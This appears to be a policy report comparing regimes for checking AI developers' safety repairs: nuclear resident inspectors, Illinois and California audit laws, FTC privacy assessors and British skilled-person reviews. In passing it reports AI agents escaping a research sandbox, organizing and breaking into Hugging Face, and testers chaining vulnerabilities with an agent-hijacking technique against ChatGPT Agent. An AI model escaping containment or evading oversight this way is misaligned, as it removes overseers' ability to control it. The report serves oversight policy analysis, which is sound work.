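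Agreements can still produce better access than a legal power that nobody has used. Before GPT-6 Astra launched, AISI tested it with some of OpenAI's protective filters turned off, whereas ENISA had to wait until after the launch. Agreements can also lead to quick repairs. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's testers combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

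OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate in that case, because an attacker could have taken over its customers' accounts and the repair took little work. The arrangement is weaker when a repair would delay a launch or halt a training run. A developer can then refuse a second test, limit what the testers see or let the agreement lapse, and the institute can only say so publicly, if the agreement permits that.

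The US government has moved from mandatory reporting toward voluntary testing. In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but there were no inspectors to check the reports. President Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June, his administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute CAISI and made it the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from AI companies, as they can from most businesses, but by autumn 2026 Congress had not authorized any agency to inspect an AI developer for safety.

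### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) probably runs the most intensive inspection regime in any civilian industry. It normally stations at least two of its own employees at each nuclear power plant as full-time resident inspectors. It moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. NRC rules require the plant's owner to give inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular employees, and they forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

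Resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch tests and maintenance, and read the log of problems workers have reported. Specialists visit to examine particular subjects such as fire protection. Inspectors also sample items from the plant's corrective action program, where the owner records faults and tracks their repair, and check whether the owner found the cause and whether the repair worked.

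Since 2000, the NRC has based its response on how serious its findings are. When a problem affects the risk of a reactor accident, analysts estimate how much it raised the annual probability of core damage and assign the problem a color.

| Color | Increase in the annual probability of core damage | NRC response to a single finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The owner corrects the problem, and routine inspection continues. |
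| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | A supplemental inspection reviews the owner's analysis of the cause and its corrective action. |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A larger supplemental inspection also makes its own assessment of how far the problem extends. |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A team examines the whole organization, including whether the plant should keep operating. |

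The supplemental inspection matters most for remediation. The owner first investigates the problem, corrects it and tells the NRC that it is ready for inspection. Inspectors then check whether the owner has understood the root cause, whether it has looked for the same fault in other equipment and the same cause behind other faults, and whether the correction is enough to prevent a recurrence. If they are not satisfied, the finding stays open and the plant remains under closer oversight.

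OpenAI's first repair in July held for less than two days and probably would not have passed inspection. An inspector checking how far the cause extended would have asked why agents were looking for ways out at all and what else they could reach.

AI regulators could copy the NRC's resident inspectors and supplemental inspections more easily than its color ratings. Nuclear engineers have spent decades building models of how pumps, valves and operators fail, so they can calculate how much one broken pump raises the risk of an accident. Nobody has a comparable model for the risk that a faulty monitor leads to a catastrophe, so an AI inspector would have to grade findings by judgment. The NRC also has leverage that the AI Office lacks, because a nuclear plant cannot operate without a license.

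### What went wrong at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor when they found a hole in the reactor vessel's steel lid. Boric acid, which plants of this type add to their cooling water, had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. The reactor's high-pressure water was held back only by a stainless steel lining that was less than half an inch thick and was not designed for that purpose. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have quickly lost cooling water.

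The corrosion developed over years while NRC inspectors were at the plant. Signs of it included rust-colored deposits on the lid and air filters that clogged within days instead of lasting the usual month or so. The inspectors knew of several of these signs but did not recognize what they meant, and the agency had considered Davis-Besse a good performer. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified or prevented the corrosion.

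Part of the failure was a false record. During a refueling in April 2000, workers tried to clean the deposits from the lid but left some behind, yet the plant's records stated that they had removed them. Anyone who checked the work only by reading those records would have approved it. Inspecting the lid itself would have exposed the problem almost two years earlier.

The NRC then missed another chance. After dangerous cracks turned up in similar nozzles at another plant, the agency asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its next refueling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but compromised and let it run until February 16, 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. He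 also found that the agency had in effect demanded proof that the plant was unsafe, when its rules required reasonable assurance that it was safe. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million.

The plant stayed shut for two years. An NRC panel drew up a checklist of what FirstEnergy had to fix, and inspectors verified the items before the agency allowed a restart in March 2004. The NRC also required outside reviewers to assess the plant every year for the next five years.

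Davis-Besse is evidence that inspectors need more than presence and access. The resident inspectors had an office at the plant and the legal right to go almost anywhere, but they missed a hole in the reactor's lid because they did not look at the metal or connect the symptoms. OpenAI's own staff made a comparable mistake with the scanning alert of June 27. To catch it, an inspector working beside them would have had to understand the scanning better than they did.

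### Whether inspections reduce harm

The best evidence on whether inspection works on average comes from *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a study of workplace safety in California by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, published in *Science* in 2012.

Inspectors usually choose workplaces where they expect problems, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with the rest would make the inspected ones look more dangerous. But California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in hazardous industries at random. Levine and colleagues matched each of 409 workplaces randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with a workplace of similar size in the same industry and region that had been eligible but not picked. They compared workers' compensation claims in the two groups before and after the inspections.

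Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers estimated that each inspection saved about $355,000 in claims and lost earnings over the following four years. They found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness, or were more likely to close, although a study of this size could miss small effects. Large claims fell as well as small ones, which suggests that employers were not simply discouraging workers from reporting injuries, since that would mainly reduce small claims, which are easier to suppress.

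The result is strong evidence that a government inspector can change what companies do, and that the change can outlast the visit. The study does not show how, because the inspectors could impose fines and it cannot separate the effect of the visit from the effect of the penalty. It also did not track whether employers fixed the hazards that inspectors had cited. It compared inspection with no inspection, so it does not show whether a private auditor would have done as well. More inspections do not always help, since an experiment with polluting factories in India found that extra inspections did little to reduce average pollution.

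It is hard to generalize from California's workplace inspections to AI developers. Workplace inspectors look for familiar hazards, such as an unguarded saw, and injuries are common enough to count. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the failures that matter most are rare, so a regulator could not expect a clear answer from a similar experiment on them.

### Expertise, speed and independence

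Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff were working on AI safety before its enforcement powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*. Christoph adds that even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to assess such models. The Commission has tried to compensate with a lead scientific adviser on testing and with its scientific panel, which it convened on October 9 to discuss the loss-of-control incidents.

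AISI's work shows that a government can assemble a capable team, at least when developers cooperate. But the EU's independence rules will make recruitment harder. The Commission would have to weigh OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire before appointing any of the four to evaluate an OpenAI model. The rules do not bar them outright, so the Commission may have to choose between experts who know the company well and experts who have no ties to it.

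Slowness is a more serious weakness. OpenAI had paused and resumed training twice on its own authority before the Commission sent its November questions. Some of the delay is necessary for fairness. For example, the Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. But the Commission has also been slow with online platforms. It opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and issued its first fine against the company two years later. Christoph argues that the early proceedings still mattered because platforms began to take compliance more seriously, though he gives no measure of the change.

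The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. The July regulation allows this when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach, even if the Commission has not yet fully proved the breach. Such measures could stop a release, but they are poorly suited to a repair to a research sandbox, where the question may be whether training can resume next week. Resident inspectors could answer that question in time. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers, which would bring the EU closer to the nuclear model.

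Inspectors also answer to governments, whose priorities can change. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could raise tensions with the United States. The Commission therefore has a diplomatic reason to go slowly, unrelated to the quality of OpenAI's repairs. The NRC also faces political pressure, even though Congress set it up as an independent agency. In May 2025, Trump ordered it to revise its oversight process to reduce what he considered unnecessary burdens, and the following month he dismissed one of its commissioners. Private auditors face less political pressure but more pressure from their clients. A legal duty to inspect and published criteria for closing a finding would make political interference in a public agency easier to detect, though they would not prevent it.

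Regulators can also come to see things as the industry does, a problem known as capture. The NRC, for example, gave too much weight to a company's costs when it compromised over Davis-Besse. With AI, capture could start earlier, with the standards themselves. Martino Lena objects that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it uses to enforce the law, because developers still partly decide what counts as safe, as a conclusive evaluation or as enough testing. An inspector who accepts those definitions could confirm that a developer meets every requirement and still miss the danger.

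Rotating inspectors helps against personal loyalty, but it doesn't stop a regulator from adopting the owner's standards. To prevent that, the regulator has to write its own test of success. In a supplemental inspection, for example, inspectors examine root causes instead of the owner's list of completed tasks. It also helps if someone can investigate the regulator. The public knows how the NRC failed at Davis-Besse because an inspector general and Congress's investigators could read the agency's files and published what they found.

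## How certified private auditing works

Under certified private auditing, the state decides who may audit, and sometimes what an audit must cover, and a private body does the checking. Supporters hope this can supply the expertise and speed that public inspectors often lack, without leaving developers to check their own work. No US state yet both certifies auditors and requires developers to use them. Illinois requires audits but does not certify the auditors. California has passed laws to certify auditors, but no developer has to hire one.

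### Regulatory markets

The theory comes mainly from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The paper describes a system in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or nonprofits. Each company that builds or uses AI, which the paper calls a "target," buys regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators develop the methods, such as monitoring hardware, risk assessment tools or complaint procedures, and the government oversees them to make sure they achieve the outcomes.

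In the leaking sandbox example, the government might require that no agent leave a research sandbox without authorization. One private regulator might install its own network sensors at the developer, while another might pay hackers to attack the sandbox every week. If both achieved the required outcome, the developer could choose whichever regulator was cheaper or less disruptive. Hadfield and Clark do not want private regulators to compete on quality, meaning how fully they achieve the public's goals. The government has to hold all of them to the same level of quality, or developers could choose the most lenient one.

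A private regulator in this scheme has more power than an auditor. It regulates the company directly, so it could presumably order a repair instead of just reporting that one is needed.

The scheme works only if the government can tell whether a private regulator is achieving the outcome, which is hard when the outcome is the absence of rare catastrophes. Hadfield and Clark accept in a later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), that their model will not work in all circumstances, but they still think governments should quickly add it to their options. They argue that private regulators can tailor their services to governments that want different outcomes, without worldwide coordination. They also point to Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who had long favored leaving AI regulation to industry but called in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies.

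Fathom, an American nonprofit, adapted the idea for state legislatures. It calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). In Fathom's version, developers volunteer for verification and get some protection from lawsuits in return. California adopted the name and a weak form of the protection.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. The bill, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The audits start a year later.

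The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only for a "large frontier developer". This means a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but few customers could train an equally powerful model without an audit.

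From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces catastrophic risks, responds to critical safety incidents and uses outside assessors. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The audit requirement begins on the same day or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer must retain an auditor every year, but the law sets no deadline for completing the audit.

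Law firms disagree about what the auditor must examine. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act's obligations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes audits "examining model risks and mitigations." According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, the audits verify compliance with the developer's own framework.

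The statute calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section," meaning Section 10. Freeman Mathis & Gary's description is correct but incomplete, because Section 10 requires developers not only to follow the framework but also to publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Skadden's description is too broad, because the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections. Crowell & Moring's could lead readers to expect the auditor to test models, but the auditor only has to check whether the developer assessed and reduced risks as it promised.

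The developer chooses the auditor, and Illinois does not license these auditors. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Accounting has an established body of standards under that name, but AI safety auditing has no equivalent, so the first auditors will have to decide which accounting practices carry over.

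### What the auditor sees and the state receives

An Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. "Materials" plainly covers policies and logs, but it is less clear whether it covers a live model or a working sandbox. An auditor who wants to try to break out of a sandbox should have the contract grant that right.

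The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, and include any recommendations for improvement. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. It must also list the audit staff and any conflicts of interest, and describe the audit methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

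Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

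A developer could properly redact details of an unrepaired hole in a sandbox, because publishing them might help attackers. But the officials who would have to decide whether the hole is serious may not see those details either, since the copy of the report that the Attorney General and the agency can request is also redacted. The law exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but the audit provisions never require a developer to provide one. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted report.

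### Whether Illinois makes the developer fix anything

The Illinois law does not expressly require a developer to correct the problems its auditor finds. The developer has to publish the report, but it does not have to accept the recommendations, set a deadline for fixes or show later that it made them. The next year's auditor does not have to review the previous year's findings either.

Audits put some indirect pressure on developers. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so a report that documents a broken promise could lead to a fine. But ignoring the auditor is not itself a violation, and a developer can return to compliance by changing the promise. Suppose the framework promises a decision on every serious alert within 30 minutes, and the auditor finds that decisions often take two hours. The developer could get a clean report in the next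 audit either by hiring more night staff or by changing the limit to three hours and publishing the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

Public embarrassment might discourage a developer from weakening its framework so obviously. A developer could also promise in its framework to correct every material audit finding by a set date and have an outsider check the corrections. Illinois requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so that promise would become enforceable. Unless customers, insurers or another state demand such a promise, however, few developers are likely to volunteer for a legal duty that their competitors don't have.

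If a federal law, regulation or guidance document imposed substantially equivalent duties, including independent audits, the Illinois law would also allow the state to let developers follow the federal requirements instead.

### What California requires

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates the official status of IVO, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state could not let industry "simply grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But companies may still assess their own AI, because the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California.

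An earlier version of SB 813 would have given the state a larger role. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a new commission that would have written minimum standards based on California law and more demanding ones based on emerging best practices. In the final law, the Government Operations Agency, an existing department, decides which auditors qualify as IVOs. It must consider existing standards and convene working groups to help identify suitable ones. But the law does not require it to decide how safe a model must be, which is the government's first task in Hadfield and Clark's theory.

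To become an independent verification organization (IVO), an auditor applies to the agency with its qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the audited company's control. The company may pay the IVO market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the findings. The IVO must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The agency can suspend or terminate the designation under procedures it has yet to write.

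IVO status is optional, but according to a summary of AB 1405 on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering from January 1, 2029. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to implement their safety frameworks, so an audit of that work would seem to count. A test of a model's capabilities probably would not count. In that case, a research organization could keep testing a developer's models without registering, even if the public thought of its work as an audit.

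AB 1405 sets stricter independence rules than Illinois does. Auditors may not take on a covered audit if any interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Licensed accountants in good standing count as meeting some of the independence and reporting requirements, which could give accounting firms an easier route into the market than AI safety researchers.

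Every covered audit report must set out the audit's scope, results and limitations, and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. It must also include "remediation measures for identified deficiencies," in Mondaq's wording. The remediation requirement goes further than the Illinois rule, under which an auditor need only include recommendations if there are any. But "remediation measures" could mean fixes the auditor proposes, fixes the company has promised or fixes it has completed. A careful auditor would say which kind each measure is. Mondaq mentions no duty for the company to carry out the measures, or for the auditor to return and check them.

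### An audit as evidence in a lawsuit

California gives developers a legal reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to the law firm's article on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

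The provision could also hurt a developer, because it applies to any audit performed to the right standard, whatever the auditor concluded. A company that received a clean report could use it to argue that it had acted carefully. But if the auditor had warned about a flaw in the sandbox and the company left it unfixed for six months, the injured party would want to show the report to the jury. This gives a developer that has already commissioned an audit a good reason to fix what the auditor finds, but a developer that expects bad news might avoid an audit or keep its scope narrow.

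SB 813 also provides that failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability, so a company that ignores the standards altogether takes on no new legal duty.

### The deadlines and the next step

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom shortened the timetable. SB 813 had given the agency until January 1, 2028, to publish the IVO requirements, procedures and criteria. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* moved that deadline to May 1, 2027. It also required the agency to set up the auditor registry by December 1, 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

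Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws were a first step toward the infrastructure for later audit requirements. She expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit." Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts and other members of Congress had introduced a bipartisan federal bill in July.

The order asked state officials to study some of those later requirements, including embedding IVOs in developers' offices and having IVOs verify safety frameworks, risk assessments and emergency shutdown mechanisms. Several of the ideas were in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

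The result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 16. It recommends compulsory verification but is not law. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised on it, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The plan resembles her theory more closely than SB 813 does. The state would set baseline standards that developers had to meet. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Verification would cover training and development as well as released models, so it could apply to a research sandbox like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from in July.

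Two changes would matter most for remediation. First, a developer that failed an IVO's test could be breaking a state standard, which, unlike its own framework, it could not rewrite. Second, the state would choose the standard. The executive order had raised the possibility of verifying frameworks against standards that an IVO considered adequate, which would have let a private body help set the standards as well as judge compliance.

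The report also proposes letting officials order an immediate shutdown when they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model. They would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. Legislators would need to decide who confirms that it has passed, and an IVO that already tests the model would be an obvious candidate.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke an IVO's license and should consider assigning auditors itself. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on December 7. Newsom is about to leave office, so a bill that passes in 2027 would go to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

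| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | California's November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; auditors must register from 2029 | Proposal that needs legislation |
| Must developers undergo audits? | Yes, every year | No | Yes, throughout training, development and use |
| Who may audit? | A competent third party that the developer picks | Registered auditors; IVO status is optional | Licensed IVOs |
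| What are the criteria? | Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Whatever state law the audit concerns | Baseline standards set by the state |
| What does the state receive? | A redacted audit report | Yearly reports from IVOs on their methods and independence | Unredacted findings |
| Must the developer fix what the auditor finds? | Not expressly | No, but the auditor must list remediation measures | It would have to meet the state's standards |

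### One audit from engagement to report

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, breaks such an audit into six practical questions: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer considers, how to assess compliance, what to disclose, how noncompliance should affect the development and release of models, and when to hold the review. The invented example below applies them to a developer in Illinois.

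The developer makes three promises in its framework. Before a new model enters a sandbox, a security team will test the sandbox with a model at least as capable as the new one. Someone will decide within 30 minutes what to do about each top-severity alert. The head of safety can stop any training run.

In October 2028, the developer hires an auditor to examine the framework's first nine months. The auditor assembles a team that includes accountants, who know how to trace records and draw samples, and AI security researchers, who know how agents escape. Before the auditor signs the contract, its staff disclose any ties to the developer. The contract lets them choose their own samples, interview employees without a manager present and test the controls themselves.

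The auditor turns each of the developer's promises into a criterion it can check. "Every top-severity alert" is clear enough, but "at least as capable" is not, so the auditor and developer agree on a measure of capability before anyone looks at the results. Otherwise, the developer would have a reason to argue for whichever measure it passed. If a promise is too vague to test, the auditor should report that it could not reach a conclusion, rather than assume the developer kept the promise.

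To check the first promise, the auditor needs a complete list of models that entered a sandbox. It takes the list from the computing cluster's records, since the security team might have forgotten some models. The records show 14 models, but the team has test results for only 12 and can produce no approved exception for the other two.

For the second promise, the auditor gets a log of about 1,400 alerts from the outside company that pages the on-call staff. The developer's agents could not have altered this log. The auditor picks 60 alerts at random and checks whether the decision on each was made on time. Two were late, so the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of all the decisions were late. If none of the 60 had been late, that upper bound would have been about 5%.

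The auditor then reads the two cases. In one, the engineer decided four minutes late. In the other, the engineer dismissed the alert as harmless without recording a decision, and the run continued for nine hours. Illinois requires the auditor to report "material" deviations but does not define the word. The auditor treats the first deviation as minor and the second as material, because the second defeated the rule's purpose.

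To test the third promise, the auditor interviews people. The policy gives the head of safety the power to stop a run, but two engineers say that the last time she tried, she had to wait for the chief executive's approval, and emails confirm this. The auditor includes this in the report too, because the law specifically requires an assessment of whether senior staff have real authority.

The developer reads a draft of the report and can correct factual errors. Within three weeks it has also tested the sandboxes of the two missing models, added a night shift and changed the policy so that the head of safety needs nobody's approval. The auditor confirms the sandbox tests from their raw results. It can confirm that the night shift exists and that the new policy is in force, but neither has operated long enough to show that it works, so the report should say that both changes have been made,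 but not that they are effective.

The auditor concludes in its report that the developer substantially complied, with three material deviations. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and officials receive the same redacted copy. The developer might black out the details of the sandbox tests for security reasons, but it would be harder to justify removing the finding about the head of safety.

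Even a perfect result would not have shown whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risks. The Centre for the Governance of AI's paper calls an assessment of that question an adequacy review, and distinguishes it from a compliance review like this one. A nine-hour delay is clearly too long when agents can organize as quickly as OpenAI's did in July, but a compliance reviewer does not have to decide whether 30 minutes is short enough. The reviewer also has to check whether the security team ran its sandbox tests, but not whether the tests are any good.

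**Consequences and follow-up.** The developer also has to decide how the findings will affect its next model, preferably before the audit. For example, it could promise not to start a large training run while a material finding about a sandbox is unresolved. If it waits for the report, it will be weighing the findings against a launch date.

Illinois does not require the auditor to return, but the contract can. In this case the auditor returns after 90 days, samples 60 alerts received since the night shift began, and finds that every decision was made on time. It also checks what happened the next time the head of safety stopped a run. Without that clause, the developer could say it had fixed both problems, and the next outside check would be a year away. A different auditor might do that check, with no duty to read the old report.

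## Private reviewers appointed under a government order

An Illinois developer may legally ignore its auditor's recommendations, but a company under a government order must fix what the government tells it to or risk punishment. Agencies seldom have enough staff to monitor those fixes for years, so many orders require the company to pay a private reviewer to report on them. American privacy law, British financial regulation and the EU's rules for online platforms all use this arrangement, and the state and federal authorities now pursuing AI developers could use it too.

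### Facebook's privacy assessors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving its users in eight ways. One charge was that Facebook claimed to certify the security of apps in its "Verified Apps" program but did not. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The order, which the FTC made final in August 2012, bound the company for 20 years. Facebook could not misrepresent how it protected users' data, had to get their consent before sharing the data more widely than their settings allowed, and had to run a comprehensive privacy program.

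The order required an independent professional to assess the program after six months and then every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval. PwC had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited a company of its size, and certify that they had worked well enough throughout the review period to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy.

In 2014, Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used a personality quiz app to collect data from Facebook. About 270,000 people installed the app, but Facebook at the time also let apps collect data on users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on as many as 87 million people. He passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper in December 2015. It told Kogan and the firm to delete the data and accepted their written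 assurances that they had. When senators asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 why Facebook had not informed the FTC, he said the company had "considered it a closed case." By then, journalists had reported that some of the data still existed.

PwC completed three assessments of Facebook's controls between 2013 and 2017 and found them effective each time. Kogan collected the data during the period covered by the 2015 assessment, and Facebook found out about it during the period covered by the 2017 assessment.

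PwC could reach these conclusions because of what the order required it to certify. It examined controls that Facebook's own managers had listed. If the list included a rule against selling users' data, PwC could confirm that Facebook had the rule and a procedure for enforcing it without learning what any particular app developer had done. Megan Gray, a former FTC lawyer, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that such assessments relied too heavily on companies' own statements to be called audits.

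PwC did notice one relevant weakness in its first assessment, finding only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked whether phone makers with access to users' data followed its rules, The New York Times reported in 2018. The FTC had the assessment for years but took no public action over the finding, which did not appear in the version it released.

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order and accepted a new order that redefined the assessor's job.

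| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor must determine | Whether the privacy controls give reasonable assurance | Whether the privacy program works, and where it has gaps or weaknesses |
| Evidence | Whatever the profession's accepted procedures call for | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing; findings cannot rest primarily on managers' assertions |
| Privacy incidents | No specific duty to report them | Facebook must report incidents affecting 500 or more users to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of discovery |
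| Contact with the board | None required | Quarterly reports to an independent privacy committee |
| FTC's control over the appointment | It can approve the assessor | It can approve and remove the assessor |

The 2019 order also prohibits Facebook from misleading the assessor and requires Zuckerberg to personally certify the company's compliance. Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that it did not change the company's incentive to collect data.

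A new assessor was then more critical than PwC had been. According to the FTC, it found gaps and weaknesses broad enough to pose substantial risks to the public. This suggests the new instructions helped, although the assessor and the privacy program had changed too. In May 2023, the FTC proposed barring the company, by then called Meta, from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program had no material gaps. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged it in court.

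The order also exposed Meta's directors to a lawsuit from pension funds that owned shares in the company. The funds accused the directors of ignoring the 2012 settlement, and the two sides settled on the second day of trial, according to LiFO's *Έκλεισε εξωδικαστικά η υπόθεση για τις ευθύνες της Meta*.

### Skilled persons in British finance

British financial regulators can send in a reviewer without first proving that a company broke a rule. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets them require a report by a "skilled person," usually an accounting, consulting or law firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It can tell the company to appoint a firm the regulator has nominated or approved. Since 2013, the regulator has also been able to appoint the firm itself. The company pays in either case. The report goes to the regulator, and the skilled person must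 be free to talk to the regulator during the work.

Regulators use these reports to diagnose problems, monitor known risks and check that firms have fixed what went wrong. A large example of the last use began in 2012, after British banks had sold small businesses complex products meant to protect them against rising interest rates. When rates fell instead, many of the businesses owed large payments. The regulator reviewed 173 sales and found that more than 90% had broken at least one of its rules. The banks agreed to reexamine their sales and compensate customers. An independent reviewer appointed under section 166 checked each customer's case, rather than certifying that the bank had a sensible process, and had to agree to every decision. The banks paid out about £2.2 billion.

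This was much closer scrutiny than Facebook received, but the reviewers could only apply the scheme they were given, so they could not help customers it left out. The regulator had let the banks exclude about a third of the sales because the customers counted as sophisticated. An independent review concluded in 2021 that this was wrong, although the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had taken over the scheme, disagreed.

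Customers also had little recourse against the reviewer. Holmcroft Properties asked the courts to review KPMG's approval of a compensation offer from Barclays. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2018 that KPMG's work was not open to judicial review, the procedure for challenging decisions by public bodies. When a state hands a decision to a private firm, the people affected can lose rights they would have had against an official. Victims of an AI incident could face the same problem if a private monitor declared the developer's repair adequate.

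The reports are usually confidential, and some take a long time. In January 2014, the FCA announced a skilled person review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. It received the final report in September 2016 and published only a summary. A parliamentary committee released the full text in February 2018.

The most useful feature of section 166 for AI is that it lets a regulator act early. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an AI regulator with this power could have chosen a reviewer and asked them whether the sandboxes were safe to use again, leaving liability for later. But section 166 applies only to financial companies.

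### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

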